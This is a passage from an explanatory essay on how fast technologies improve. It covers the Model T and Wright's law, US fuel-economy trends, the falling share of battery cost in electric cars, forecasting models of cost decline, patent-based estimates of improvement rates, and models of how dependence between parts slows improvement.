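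Stationary power avoids the weight problem. Gibbons and Kleen note that manufacturers are developing truck-type systems to power data centres, and using one design for trucks and buildings would raise production of both. *Cost Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Proton Exchange Membrane Fuel Cell Stationary Power* considers using such systems to turn stored hydrogen back into electricity for the grid. A plant of this kind might run less than 10% of the year, so a stack built to last 25,000 to 30,000 hours could serve for 30 years. The IEA describes progress in the power sector as slow and concentrated in Japan and South Korea, and South Korea's outlook has become more cautious.

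## Vehicles: fast parts inside a slow whole

Most drivers get batteries and fuel cells as parts of a vehicle, along with the body, seats, tyres and thousands of other components. Vehicles have mostly improved slowly, except at the start of mass production, when one American car got cheaper about as fast as solar panels have since 1980.

### The Model T

According to Commoncog, the average list price of Ford's Model T fell from $3,300 in 1909 to $950 in 1922, both in 1958 dollars. Ford's yearly output rose from 18,000 cars to 1.3 million over the same period. The price fell 9% a year (k = 0.096), compared with 10% a year for solar modules.

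According to Michel Baudin's blog (2011), the consultant Bruce Henderson found that the Ford Model T's price followed Wright's law from 1908 to 1927. Commoncog's figures allow a rough estimate of the learning rate. If output grew smoothly between 1909 and 1922, cumulative production rose about 250-fold, or eight doublings. The price fell to 29% of its starting level, so each doubling cut it by about 14%. That is less than the 20% for lithium-ion cells, but the price still fell quickly because cumulative production doubled about every 20 months.

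Henry Ford usually cut the price first and then looked for savings to make the new price profitable. Many of the savings came from new ways of making parts. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* explains that the company stamped the rear axle housing and crankcase from sheet steel, which was cheaper than the usual casting. Engineers needed 11 months to work out how to stamp the crankcase.

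The figures for Ford's own costs are harder to interpret. O'Reilly's *Better, Simpler Strategy* gives the cost of making one car as $1,300 in 1909 and $840 in 1926, a drop of only 35%, while wages tripled. But the car's launch price was $850, so the $1,300 can't be in dollars of the time, and it is unclear what the two figures are measured in.

The price was bound to fall more slowly once Ford's output stopped multiplying. On the same assumption of smooth growth, Ford had made about 4.6 million cars by the end of 1922. At 1.3 million a year, doubling that total would take three and a half years, so a 14% learning rate would lower the price by only about 4% a year.

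The company had also tied itself to one design, and experience with one design carries over only partly to the next. In a 1974 article, William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne argued that Ford's cost-cutting had reduced its ability to innovate, according to AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*. When buyers began to want a more modern car, Ford had to stop making the Model T in 1927 and shut its main factory for months to prepare for the Model A.

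### What buyers got from better engines

Later progress in car engineering is easy to miss because buyers took most of it as extra power and size. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how much more fuel-efficient American cars would have become between 1980 and 2006 if their power and size had not grown.

Knittel used data on nearly every model on sale in the US in those years, with more than 14,000 entries for cars and 12,000 for light trucks. He regressed the logarithm of miles per gallon on the logarithms of weight, horsepower and torque (the engine's turning force), with a separate term for each year. The coefficients on weight and power show how much extra weight or power lowers miles per gallon at a given level of technology. The term for each year shows how much farther a car of the same weight and power could go on a gallon than in 1980.

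For passenger cars, a 10% cut in weight is associated with about 4.2% more miles per gallon, and a 10% cut in horsepower with 2.6% more. Fuel economy rose by 15% from 1980 to 2006, but it could have risen by nearly 60% if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels.

MIT News reports that the average vehicle's weight rose 26% and its horsepower 107% over the period. Knittel's passenger-car coefficients imply that the extra power lowered fuel economy by about 17% and the extra weight by about 9%, or 25% together. A 60% gain followed by a 25% loss leaves a net gain of 20%, close to the actual figure. The shift from cars to light trucks probably explains some of the difference.

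The 60% works out at about 1.9% a year for cars and 1.8% for light trucks, which is within the range that Smil considers ordinary. The improvements included fuel injection in place of carburettors, more valves per cylinder and gearboxes with more speeds. Progress was fastest in the early 1980s, at about 3.5% a year for cars, when petrol was expensive and the government was tightening its fuel economy standards. Knittel found that progress correlated with both, which suggests that high petrol prices and tighter standards speed up car engineering, though 26 yearly observations can't establish much about cause.

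The estimate may be too high, because carmakers may have spent more on fuel-saving technology per car over time, and the yearly terms would count that spending as progress. Knittel added several indirect measures of such spending and concluded that the bias was probably small. An earlier study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling put the potential gain from 1987 to 2004 at 12%, while Knittel's results imply 22% for the same years. Knittel attributes the gap to their rough measures of engine efficiency and drag, which would tend to make their estimate too low.

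### Fuel economy since 1975

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new model since 1975. The average new vehicle got 13.1 miles per gallon that year and 27.2 in the 2024 model year (EPA, 2026). That is an average gain of 1.5% a year, so fuel economy took almost half a century to double.

| Model year | Miles per gallon | Weight (pounds) | Horsepower | Seconds from 0 to 60 mph | Light trucks' share |
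|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.1 | 4,060 | 137 | not available | 19% |
| 1980 | 19.2 | 3,228 | 104 | 15.6 | 17% |
| 1990 | 21.2 | 3,426 | 135 | 11.5 | 30% |
| 2000 | 19.8 | 3,821 | 181 | 9.8 | 41% |
| 2010 | 22.6 | 4,001 | 214 | 8.8 | 37% |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 4,354 | 258 | 7.5 | 66% |

Average fuel economy fell between the late 1980s and 2004, even though engineers were improving engines every year. Since 2004, fuel economy, weight and power have generally risen together.

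Progress has probably been faster since Knittel's study than before it. Knittel calculated that fuel economy would rise 29% from 2006 to 2020 if progress was average and weight, power and the mix of cars and trucks stayed the same. EPA's figures, which use a different test scale, show a 26% rise, even though vehicles became heavier and more powerful and a larger share were trucks.

Much of the recent gain in fuel economy has come from battery cars and plug-in hybrids. According to EPA, the average rose by 2.3 miles per gallon between 2019 and 2024, but by only 1.0 without them. The agency abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. If Knittel is right that standards speed up progress, petrol cars may improve more slowly from here.

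### Engine software and the engine

Some parts of a car improve very quickly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* estimates that engine-control software improves by 176% a year, combustion engines by 14%, batteries and fuel cells by 13%, electric motors by 9% and towing hitches by 3%. The study infers these rates from patents, using a formula fitted to 30 technologies with measured rates. The formula is based on the finding that technologies tend to improve faster when their patents are more central in the citation network.

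The estimate of 14% a year for engines looks too high for anything a driver would notice. At that rate, engines would have become 30 times better between 1980 and 2006. In Knittel's data, the average car engine went from about 32 horsepower per litre to 77 over that period, a gain of 3.4% a year. The patent method may be measuring a different kind of performance, or it may be wrong about engines. Its ranking, with software far ahead of machinery, is easier to believe.

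Engine software can double in performance in under a year and still do little for the car. Its job is to measure conditions in the engine and adjust the engine to suit them, which at best makes the engine run as well as its design allows. Knittel cites figures from the carmaker Isuzu that put the efficiency of petrol engines at 25 to 30%, and no amount of calculation will turn most of the remaining heat into motion. (Driverless cars, where software does a different job, come up in a later section.)

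### The arithmetic of a product made of parts

The cost of a product is the sum of the costs of its parts. The rate at which the whole gets cheaper is therefore an average of the parts' rates, weighted by each part's share of the cost:

k = s1·k1 + s2·k2 + … + sn·kn

Here k is the rate at which the whole product's cost falls, s1 is the first part's share of the cost, and k1 is the rate at which the first part gets cheaper. A part that gets more expensive has a negative rate. The shares add up to 1. As with the fuel cell stack, a part that gets cheaper faster than the others makes up less of the total each year, so k moves towards the rate of the slowest parts.

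A hypothetical electric car costs $30,000 and has a 60 kilowatt-hour battery pack. At $104 per kilowatt-hour, BloombergNEF's average for electric cars in 2026, the pack costs $6,240. In this example, only the battery gets cheaper.

| Pack price per kWh | Pack cost | Cost of the car | Battery's share | Saving from this halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $104 | $6,240 | $30,000 | 21% | |
| $52 | $3,120 | $26,880 | 12% | $3,120 (10%) |
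| $26 | $1,560 | $25,320 | 6% | $1,560 (6%) |
| $13 | $780 | $24,540 | 3% | $780 (3%) |

Each halving of the battery's cost is the same percentage improvement but saves half as much money as the one before. Even if the battery were free, the car would still cost $23,760.

If pack prices resumed their long-run fall of 15% a year (k = 0.16), the car would at first get cheaper by 0.21 × 0.16, or about 3.3% a year. After the pack price had halved three times, some 13 years later, the car would get cheaper by 0.5% a year. The first halving looks achievable, since McKerracher reports that the cheapest storage packs already sold for $50 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. The third halving, to $13, does not look achievable, at least with lithium, because the lithium alone cost about that much per kilowatt-hour at its recent peak price.

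The other parts could also become more expensive. If their cost rose by 1% a year while battery costs kept falling by 15% a year, the car's cost would fall for about eight years, to roughly $27,500, and then rise.

This limit is fairly new. McKerracher puts the average pack price in 2010 at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 dollars, so the same pack would have cost about $88,000 then. If the other parts had cost what they do now, the battery would have made up 79% of the car's price, and the whole car would have been getting cheaper by about 12% a year, nearly as fast as the battery. Battery improvements now lower the price of a car less, mainly because batteries have already become cheap.

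### Electric-car prices in 2026

Measured prices are consistent with this. Küstür (2026), in *Elektrikli otomobillerde fiyat farkı yüzde 10’a kadar indi*, describes a German study of more than 100,000 data points, which found that the inflation-adjusted price of electric cars with similar features fell by about 18% between 2020 and 2025, or 3.9% a year. Sticker prices have fallen less steadily, partly because carmakers put some of their battery savings into bigger batteries and more equipment. According to IEA (2026), German electric-car prices had been rising for years before they declined.

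Researchers have published many learning rates for batteries, but measured ones for whole electric cars are hard to find. The German figure allows a rough estimate. If the world's cumulative production of electric cars doubled about three times in those five years, an 18% fall in price means a learning rate of about 6%, less than a third of the rate for lithium-ion cells. This estimate uses one country's prices over one short period, and those prices will have depended on competition as well as costs.

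Whether an electric car costs more than a petrol one depends heavily on the country. In China, 70% of the battery cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than comparable conventional cars, according to *EVs Are Already Cheaper in China* (Fazal, 2026). In Mexico, battery cars have reached the same average price as conventional ones, which the IEA attributes to Chinese imports. In Turkey, the average price gap shrank from over 30% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025, which Küstür attributes to local production and tax breaks as well as cheaper batteries.

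Electric cars still cost more than petrol cars in most of Europe and in North America. McKerracher thinks expensive batteries are a big part of the reason. At BloombergNEF's regional averages for 2026, a 60 kilowatt-hour pack costs about $2,500 more in Europe than in China, and about $3,400 more in North America. The price gap with petrol cars is narrowing in some European countries as they import more electric cars from China.

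### Slow costs and sudden adoption

A product can get cheaper slowly and still take over a market quickly, because buyers compare its price with a rival's. In the example above, halving the price of the battery cuts the cost of the car by only 10%. But if a similar petrol car costs $27,000, that 10% is enough to make the electric car the cheaper of the two.

In China, electric cars made up more than half of all car sales for the first time in 2025, according to the IEA. Worldwide, petrol cars fell from 73% of new car sales in 2021 to 49% in the first half of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Gas cars fall below 50% of global new car sales*). Hybrids, which still burn petrol, gained as much of that share as electric cars did.

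Trucks changed even faster. Sales of electric heavy trucks in China tripled in 2025 to more than 200,000, and the IEA found that one in four trucks sold there was electric. In some cases, a Chinese electric truck already costs no more than a diesel one over five years, including fuel. Cheap batteries are part of the reason. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that packs for buses and commercial vehicles cost $107 per kilowatt-hour in China and $207 elsewhere. The Chinese government also paid owners up to about $20,000 to replace an old truck, which covered 20 to 50% of an electric truck's extra cost.

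Policy helped these products overtake their rivals, so policy changes can also set them back. Global electric-car sales fell 8% from a year earlier to about 3.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of policy changes in China and the US, according to the IEA. But sales in many other countries grew strongly. Sales of electric two- and three-wheelers more than doubled in Southeast Asia, where buyers are sensitive to fuel prices.

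Replacing a part can also produce a jump in performance that improving it could not. By EPA's figures, the most fuel-efficient non-hybrid petrol car did 53.4 miles per gallon in 1990 and 41.6 in 2024. The best electric car of the 2025 model year does the equivalent of 144.8, not counting the energy lost in generating the electricity. The best one in 2015 did 121.3, so since the switch the best electric cars have improved by about 1.8% a year, almost exactly the rate Knittel found for petrol cars.

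## How improvement rates compare across many technologies

The five technologies covered so far range from chips, which improve by 30 to 40% a year, to the fuel economy of cars, which improves by less than 2%. Five cases are too few to show which end of that range is typical. Researchers have tried to find out by collecting data on dozens of technologies, and later by using patents to estimate rates for nearly all technologies.

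### Rival cost laws

Nagy and colleagues tested which of six formulas best predicts the cost of a technology. Their 62 technologies included chemicals, beer, gas pipelines and transistors, each with 10 to 39 consecutive years of data on cost and production. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tested Goddard's law, a theory of pure economies of scale in which cost depends only on how much the industry makes in the current year. Two other formulas each combined two of these laws, and the sixth was Wright's law with a one-year delay.

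The researchers compared the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to some past date, forecasting later costs, and checking the forecasts against what happened. This method penalises formulas that fit the past well only because they have more adjustable parameters. One formula, a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison.

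Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was clearly worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as current scale. But these differences were about a tenth as large as the differences in predictability between technologies, so the accuracy of a forecast depends much more on the technology than on the choice of law.

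In data from Nagy and colleagues, computer hardware followed the same formulas as beer and pipelines, and only its faster rate of improvement was unusual. They contrast this with a remark by Bill Gates that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has "spoiled and deeply confused" everyone.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the test for experience curves on 51 products, and gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. Its forecasts were still only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction. The two laws are hard to tell apart because cumulative production grows smoothly. If production grows about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production varies from year to year only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of production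 itself.

Wartime is an exception, because governments raised production abruptly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a later study by Lafond and others of military products in the Second World War, which attributed roughly half of the fall in cost to experience and half to a trend that would have happened anyway. This is better evidence that production lowers costs than the data on the 51 products, but it also suggests that experience curves fitted to peacetime data overstate the effect of production.

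The learning rates implied by the 51 products vary widely, from about 5% per doubling of cumulative production for wind turbines to 23% for solar panels and 44% for transistors. The rate for American milk is 83%, although its performance measure improved by only 2% a year. The rate is so high because cumulative production grew by just 0.7% a year, and at that pace it would take about a century to double.

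### Forecasting the size of the error

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond tried to provide one, using a model that statisticians call a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling) and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The older method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every departure from it as temporary, whereas a random walk treats shocks as permanent. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year, the random-walk forecast for each later year is also 20% higher than it would have been, with improvement continuing from the higher cost.

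For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

if σ is known. The first term comes from the shocks between now and then, which pile up. The second comes from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of μ. An error in the slope does twice as much damage over twice the distance, so its square grows with τ², and a longer history reduces it.

If a technology's cost falls about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 10%, its forecast cost in ten years is 37% of its present level. When the forecast is based on only five past yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of 1.7 either way at ten years and 2.7 at twenty. With 30 past changes, these factors shrink to 1.4 and 1.8.

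Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made forecasts from every possible starting year, using the previous six years of costs to predict up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the size that the theory predicted so that they could pool the errors for products as different as milk and memory chips.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year often follows another. Farmer and Lafond added a single parameter for this, the same for every technology, and set it at the value that best matched the errors. The match in overall size is therefore partly built in. The formula also matched how errors grew over 20 different horizons and how often large errors occurred, which the fitting didn't guarantee. Forecasts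 improved with longer histories, at least up to 16 years, as one would expect if each technology's rate is fairly stable.

Actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead. There are few data at that range, so this could be chance, but a sceptic of long extrapolations would expect errors in this direction.

The rates fall into two groups. Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved at rates (k) of 36% to 84% a year, while the other 48 technologies improved at 1% to 12%. The median for all 53 is about 7%. Faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically. On the fitted line, yearly shocks are about 10% for a technology that improves by 10% a year, and about 40% for one that improves by 50%.

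### Measured performance in 28 fields

Cost per unit does not capture improvements in the unit itself. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the television sets in their data got far better over time, while the data include only their price. Magee and colleagues instead measured performance, or performance per dollar, in 28 technology domains. The improvement rates they found range from 3% a year for electric motors, measured in watts per kilogram, to 65% a year for optical telecommunications, measured in bandwidth times distance per dollar.

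Triulzi and Magee list these technologies and two more, for a total of 30. Ten improve at more than 30% a year, and six of those process, store or send information. The other four are 3D printing, light-emitting diodes and two kinds of medical scanner. Eleven of the 30 improve at less than 10% a year, among them batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines. Several fields missing from the cost data improve at rates between 12% and 36%, so the gap in that range was partly due to which data were available.

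Magee and colleagues found good exponential fits of performance against time, but fits against the number of patents were very poor in nine of the 28 domains. In those nine, performance kept improving exponentially although inventive activity, as measured by patents, did not follow the same pattern. An earlier version of the study concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run change across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in a given factory. Wright's 1936 study and Ford's Model T are examples of the single-design case.

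### Estimating rates from patents

Long performance records exist for few technologies, and the 30 measured domains cover less than 15% of American patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* tries to estimate rates for the rest. The American and international patent classifications sort inventions by different principles, so the study looked at where they overlap and treated each overlap that contained at least 100 patents as a domain. This gave 1,757 domains, which cover 97% of the American patents granted between 1976 and 2015.

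The rate comes from the pattern of citations. Each patent cites earlier ones, so patents form a network, and a patent is central if many of the citation chains that link other patents run through it. Raw centrality depends on a patent's age and field. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number and ages of each patent's citations and the share that stayed within its field. They compared each patent's real score with its shuffled scores and ranked the result from 0 to 1 against patents of the same year. The average rank in a domain, X, goes into the formula

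k = exp(6.217·X − 4.974)

with a further correction for working in logarithms. Before that correction, a domain with an average rank of 0.5 gets an estimate of 15% a year, one at 0.6 gets 29% and one at 0.7 gets 54%.

The two constants come from a regression on the 30 technologies with measured rates. Centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in rates in that sample, according to *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020). An earlier measure by Benson and Magee, based on how important and up to date a field's patents were, had a correlation of 0.76 with the rates, which means it accounted for about 58% of the variation.

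The average domain improves by 19% a year by this method, but a minority of very fast ones raises that average. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains improve faster than chips, which improve by 36.5% a year in the study's estimate. More than half of those 201 are in computers and communications, a category with only a tenth of all domains. The 20 fastest are all related to software. Candles, hand tools, clothes hangers and hammocks are the slowest, at about 3%.

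Most of the technologies in earlier sections have both measured and estimated improvement rates. The table's first two columns of figures come from Triulzi and Magee, who compared measured rates with estimates based on each technology's own patents. The last column gives the estimates for the broader domains in the survey of 1,757.

| Technology | Measured | Estimated from its own patents | Estimated for the broad domain |
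|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 36.3% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 12.1% | 13.3%, with fuel cells |
| Fuel cells | 14.4% | 21.4% | 13.3%, with batteries |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 7.7% | 8.8% |

The ranking is sensible, but the estimates for engines and motors are more than double the measured rates. The patent method overestimates ten of the 11 technologies with measured rates below 10%, typically by about 70%. Imperfect predictors pull estimates towards the middle, so slow technologies look faster than they are. The true share of domains improving at less than 12.5% a year is therefore probably higher than 60%.

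The fastest estimated rates are less certain. The highest, 228.8% for software that manages networks, would mean a nearly tenfold improvement every year if it is a value of k. The fastest of the 30 technologies in the calibration set improved at 65%, and none of them is software, because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods. For electronic computation, the most similar technology in the set, the patent estimate was 102% and the measured rate was 33%. There is good evidence that most technologies improve far more slowly than chips, but the claim that 201 improve faster depends on applying the formula well beyond the data used to calibrate it.

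The journal Research Policy published the study in 2021 with slightly different numbers. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives improvement rates from 2% to 216%, and a different software domain is fastest. As before, the study covers 1,757 domains, and more than 80% of them improve at less than 25%. MIT News gives the chip rate as 36.5% in one place and 42% in another. At 42%, fewer than 201 domains in the earlier version would have improved faster than chips.

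### Technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, petrol, American corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. That suits their question, which is how well one can forecast technologies that are improving. But they chose which to drop using each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their test therefore leaves out the errors a forecaster would have made by extrapolating a promising early trend in one of the 13.

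Nuclear power is the worst case, with costs rising about 13% a year over the 20 years in the data. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of its cost in the US were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Part of the rise came from making plants safer, an improvement that appears only as an increase in cost per kilowatt-hour.

Coal, whose price has no long-term trend, is not among the 66 technologies. Farmer and Lafond also report no long-term trend in the prices of more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed as much as tenfold over a century. Trends can also reverse, as with the cost of building coal-fired power stations, which fell for decades and then started to rise around 1980.

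The 53 that remained are not a random sample either. Most come from a database of previously published curves, and people tend to publish a curve when it shows a clear pattern. Lafond and colleagues say that their own data, drawn from the same source, probably have "a strong sample bias". Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. These series end before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the raw material for plastics and synthetic fibres.

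The patent survey largely avoids this selection bias because it covers nearly every field in which people file patents. But its formula was calibrated on 30 technologies with long performance records. People keep such records more often in fields where performance keeps improving, so the calibration is still subject to selection bias.

### Smil's slow technologies

Smil's essay in IEEE Spectrum starts from the other end. He calculated growth rates for things that modern life depends on:

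- American corn yields have risen 2% a year since 1950.
- The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose 1.5% a year over the twentieth century, or 1.8% if the comparison ends with plants that combine gas and steam turbines.
- The light that indoor lamps give per watt rose 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014, and outdoor lamps managed 3.1%.
- The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010.
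- New American passenger cars went from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, or 2.5% a year. That leaves out SUVs and pickups.
- Intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6% a year between the ocean liners of 1900 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, then stayed where it was.

Smil concludes that innovation outside microchips proceeds at rates "lower by an order of magnitude". His figures look sound. Triulzi and Magee report a lower rate for corn than he does, with hybrid varieties gaining 1.2% a year between 1996 and 2015.

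Smil's examples may not represent technology in general. Nearly all describe mature industries, and most measure efficiency, which has a physical ceiling. Other measures show faster improvement. The light that a dollar buys from incandescent bulbs grew 4.5% a year between 1883 and 1990, and the light from a single LED lamp grew 36% a year between 1972 and 2009. Combustion engines gained 5.7% a year in power per kilogram over the twentieth century, more than twice the rate at which Smil's cars gained miles per gallon. Only about ten of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies improved as slowly as Smil's examples usually did.

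Smil and the forecasters each chose a sample that favors their case, though probably not on purpose. The median in the cost data is 7% a year and the patent method is biased upward, so a typical technology probably improves by 5 to 10% a year. That is several times faster than most of Smil's examples and several times slower than chips. But technologies don't matter equally, and Smil's low figures are for food, steel, electricity and transport, which are a large part of what people need.

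### Exponentials and S-curves

Forecasters have long disagreed about whether a technology's performance follows an exponential or only the steep part of an S-curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* favors the exponential and, much like Kurzweil, argues that S-curves describe single components, product generations or companies rather than the technology as a whole. It cites the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that the flattening in his data was specific to individual firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that an apparent plateau in the optical equipment for printing chips did not last.

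Triulzi and Magee fit their rates only to record-breaking data points, so when a technology stops breaking records, it adds no new data and its measured rate doesn't fall. Their series for passenger aircraft, measured as passengers carried times speed, has 12 points between 1926 and 1975 and gives a rate of 12.2% a year. The fit is excellent (R² = 0.98), but it would have been useless as a forecast. If the rate had continued for another 30 years, the best airliner of 2005 would have been 39 times as good on this measure as the best one of 1975, for example by carrying many thousands of people.

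Short data series can't settle the dispute, because 15 or 20 noisy points often fit either shape. Farmer and Lafond's test shows that exponential trends are likely to hold for about a decade in technologies that are still improving, but it provides little evidence about when those trends end.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing performance with adoption. Wagenvoort and colleagues' S-curves describe how much of a technology people use, which has to level off because markets are finite, while cost can keep falling. Tankwa, in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that the trouble with S-curves usually lies in how people read them. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this research at Oxford, centering on time-series models of performance curves, and ends with a research agenda.

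If Wright's law is right, cost falls more and more slowly once yearly output stops growing, as in the Model T example. An S-curve in adoption would therefore flatten the cost curve too, some years after the market filled up.

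## Why some technologies improve faster than others

The fastest-improving technology that Magee and colleagues measured has an improvement rate (k) about 22 times that of the slowest. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by the physics of each device, how tightly its parts depend on one another, how people make and install it, and how much research and demand it attracts. They have tested some of these explanations on dozens of technologies, but the evidence for one of the most important, the effect of size, comes from only two technologies.

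### A shared pool of ideas

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee assume that inventors in every field draw on the same pool of ideas, meaning ways of putting natural effects to use. For example, light inside a dense material can reflect off the inner surface instead of escaping, and one idea based on this effect is a glass fibre that carries light along its length. Engineers have used the same effect in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting.

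New ideas come from combining old ones. Each year, the basic simulation pairs up the ideas, and each pair has a 25% chance of producing a new idea. A pool of 100 ideas forms 50 pairs and gains about 12 ideas, and a larger pool gains proportionally more. The pool therefore grows exponentially, at a rate K = ln(1 + 0.25/2), or 0.118.

A fixed set of basic ideas eventually runs out of new combinations. If each idea can appear only once in a combination, ten basic ideas allow 1,023 combinations. Science then has to supply new basic ideas, and scientists need better instruments from technology to find them. In simulations that started with five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, the pool of ideas grew in bursts separated by long stalls, and K fell to between 0.04 and 0.055.

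An idea also has to work in a particular device. Changing one part often affects others, and designers reject a change that helps one part but makes the whole device worse. In the model, d is the number of parts that a change affects, including the changed part. When the pool of ideas grows by 1%, the number of ideas a device has absorbed grows by only 1/d percent.

The ideas that survive improve some dimension of the design, such as the width of a transistor. A is the percentage by which performance rises when that dimension improves by 1%. For chips, A is about 3, because speed rises in proportion to the shrinkage and density rises with its square. Bigger engines produce more power per litre because they lose a smaller share of their heat through the walls, but the gain is at most proportional to their length, so A is at most 1.

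Putting the steps together, the pool grows at K, the ideas absorbed by a device grow at K/d, and performance grows A times as fast as that:

k = K·A/d

Suppose two fields share a K of 0.118. In the first, A is 3 and parts are independent, so d is 1. Its k is 0.354, and its performance doubles about every two years. In the second, A is 1 and each change affects three parts, so d is 3. Its k is 0.039, and its performance takes about 18 years to double. After 20 years, performance is nearly 1,200 times its starting level in the first field and 2.2 times in the second, although inventors in both had the same ideas available. If K rose by half, both values of k would also rise by half, and the first would still be nine times the second.

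The first field's rate is close to the measured 36% for chips only by coincidence, because the simulation's 25% chance of success was chosen for convenience and the true K is only roughly known. With A between 1 and 4 and d between 1 and 6, the model can produce a 24-fold range of rates, which covers the range in the data. This is weak support for the model, because adjusting two numbers per field can make it match almost any rate.

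Measuring A and d separately would provide better support. The paper's only examples for A are chips and combustion engines, and it says a proper test would need at least ten fields. Farmer and Lafond's data agree with another prediction, that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically.

In the model, growth stays exponential only if inventive effort also grows with the pool. Otherwise, there are too few people to try the combinations. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep density growing at a constant rate.

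The price of lithium-ion cells fell by 13% a year, while their energy density rose by only 4 or 5%. This doesn't fit Basnet and Magee's description of a field's rate of improvement as roughly the same whichever performance measure they use. Their equation can account for the difference if A depends on the measure, but then A has to be determined separately for each one.

### Parts that depend on each other

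The 1/d in the equation comes from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), which models a product as a set of parts, or steps in a manufacturing process, each with its own cost. At each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and every part that depends on it. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the inventor keeps the change.

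Suppose redesigning a part gives it a random cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and inventors have already reduced each part's cost to 0.1. A change that affects only one part has a one in ten chance of lowering the total cost. A change that affects three parts lowers it only if their new costs total less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. Dependence between parts slows improvement more as the product gets cheaper.

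In the long run, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts at improvement, with exponent 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part and d is the number of parts each change affects. If attempts grow in proportion to production, this gives Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. With γ equal to 1, the learning rate is 50% when parts are independent (d = 1), 29% when each change affects two parts, 21% when it affects three and 11% when it affects six. Solar panels and lithium-ion cells both have the common learning rate of about 20%, which corresponds to γd of about 3.

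A product with thousands of independent parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten, because the number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. More parts only lengthen the period before cost starts falling steadily.

In real products, some parts affect more of the others when changed. The part that improves slowest then becomes a bottleneck, limiting the gain from faster-improving parts and making up a growing share of the cost. With a single bottleneck, cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, because successful changes to that part are rare but large. With several equally bad bottlenecks, the drops average out and the cost curve looks smooth.

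As McNerney and colleagues acknowledge, real inventors don't guess at random. Inventors also redesign products so that fewer parts depend on each other. Another difficulty is that γ is hard to measure separately from d. The most direct test would compare learning rates with charts of which parts affect which. Engineers make these charts by interviewing the people who design each part, but only one seems to be available for a field with a known improvement rate.

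Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used the wording of patents to estimate how much a technology's parts or functions interfere with one another. Two researchers read 60 patents to find words that inventors tend to use when describing such interference. They chose "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They dropped "problem" because it referred to something else in 42% of cases. They then counted the six words in about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 technologies.

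Technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002) and accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies.

Basnet and Magee's count of fault-related words in patents is the best evidence that dependence between parts matters, but it is a crude measure. Aircraft and power transmission had some of the highest counts, as expected. CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest, even though they are complex machines. The count may partly reflect a field's age, since inventors in mature fields probably write more about fixing known faults. Basnet and Magee also had to leave out genome sequencing, because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the word count meant little.

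### Why power is harder to divide than information

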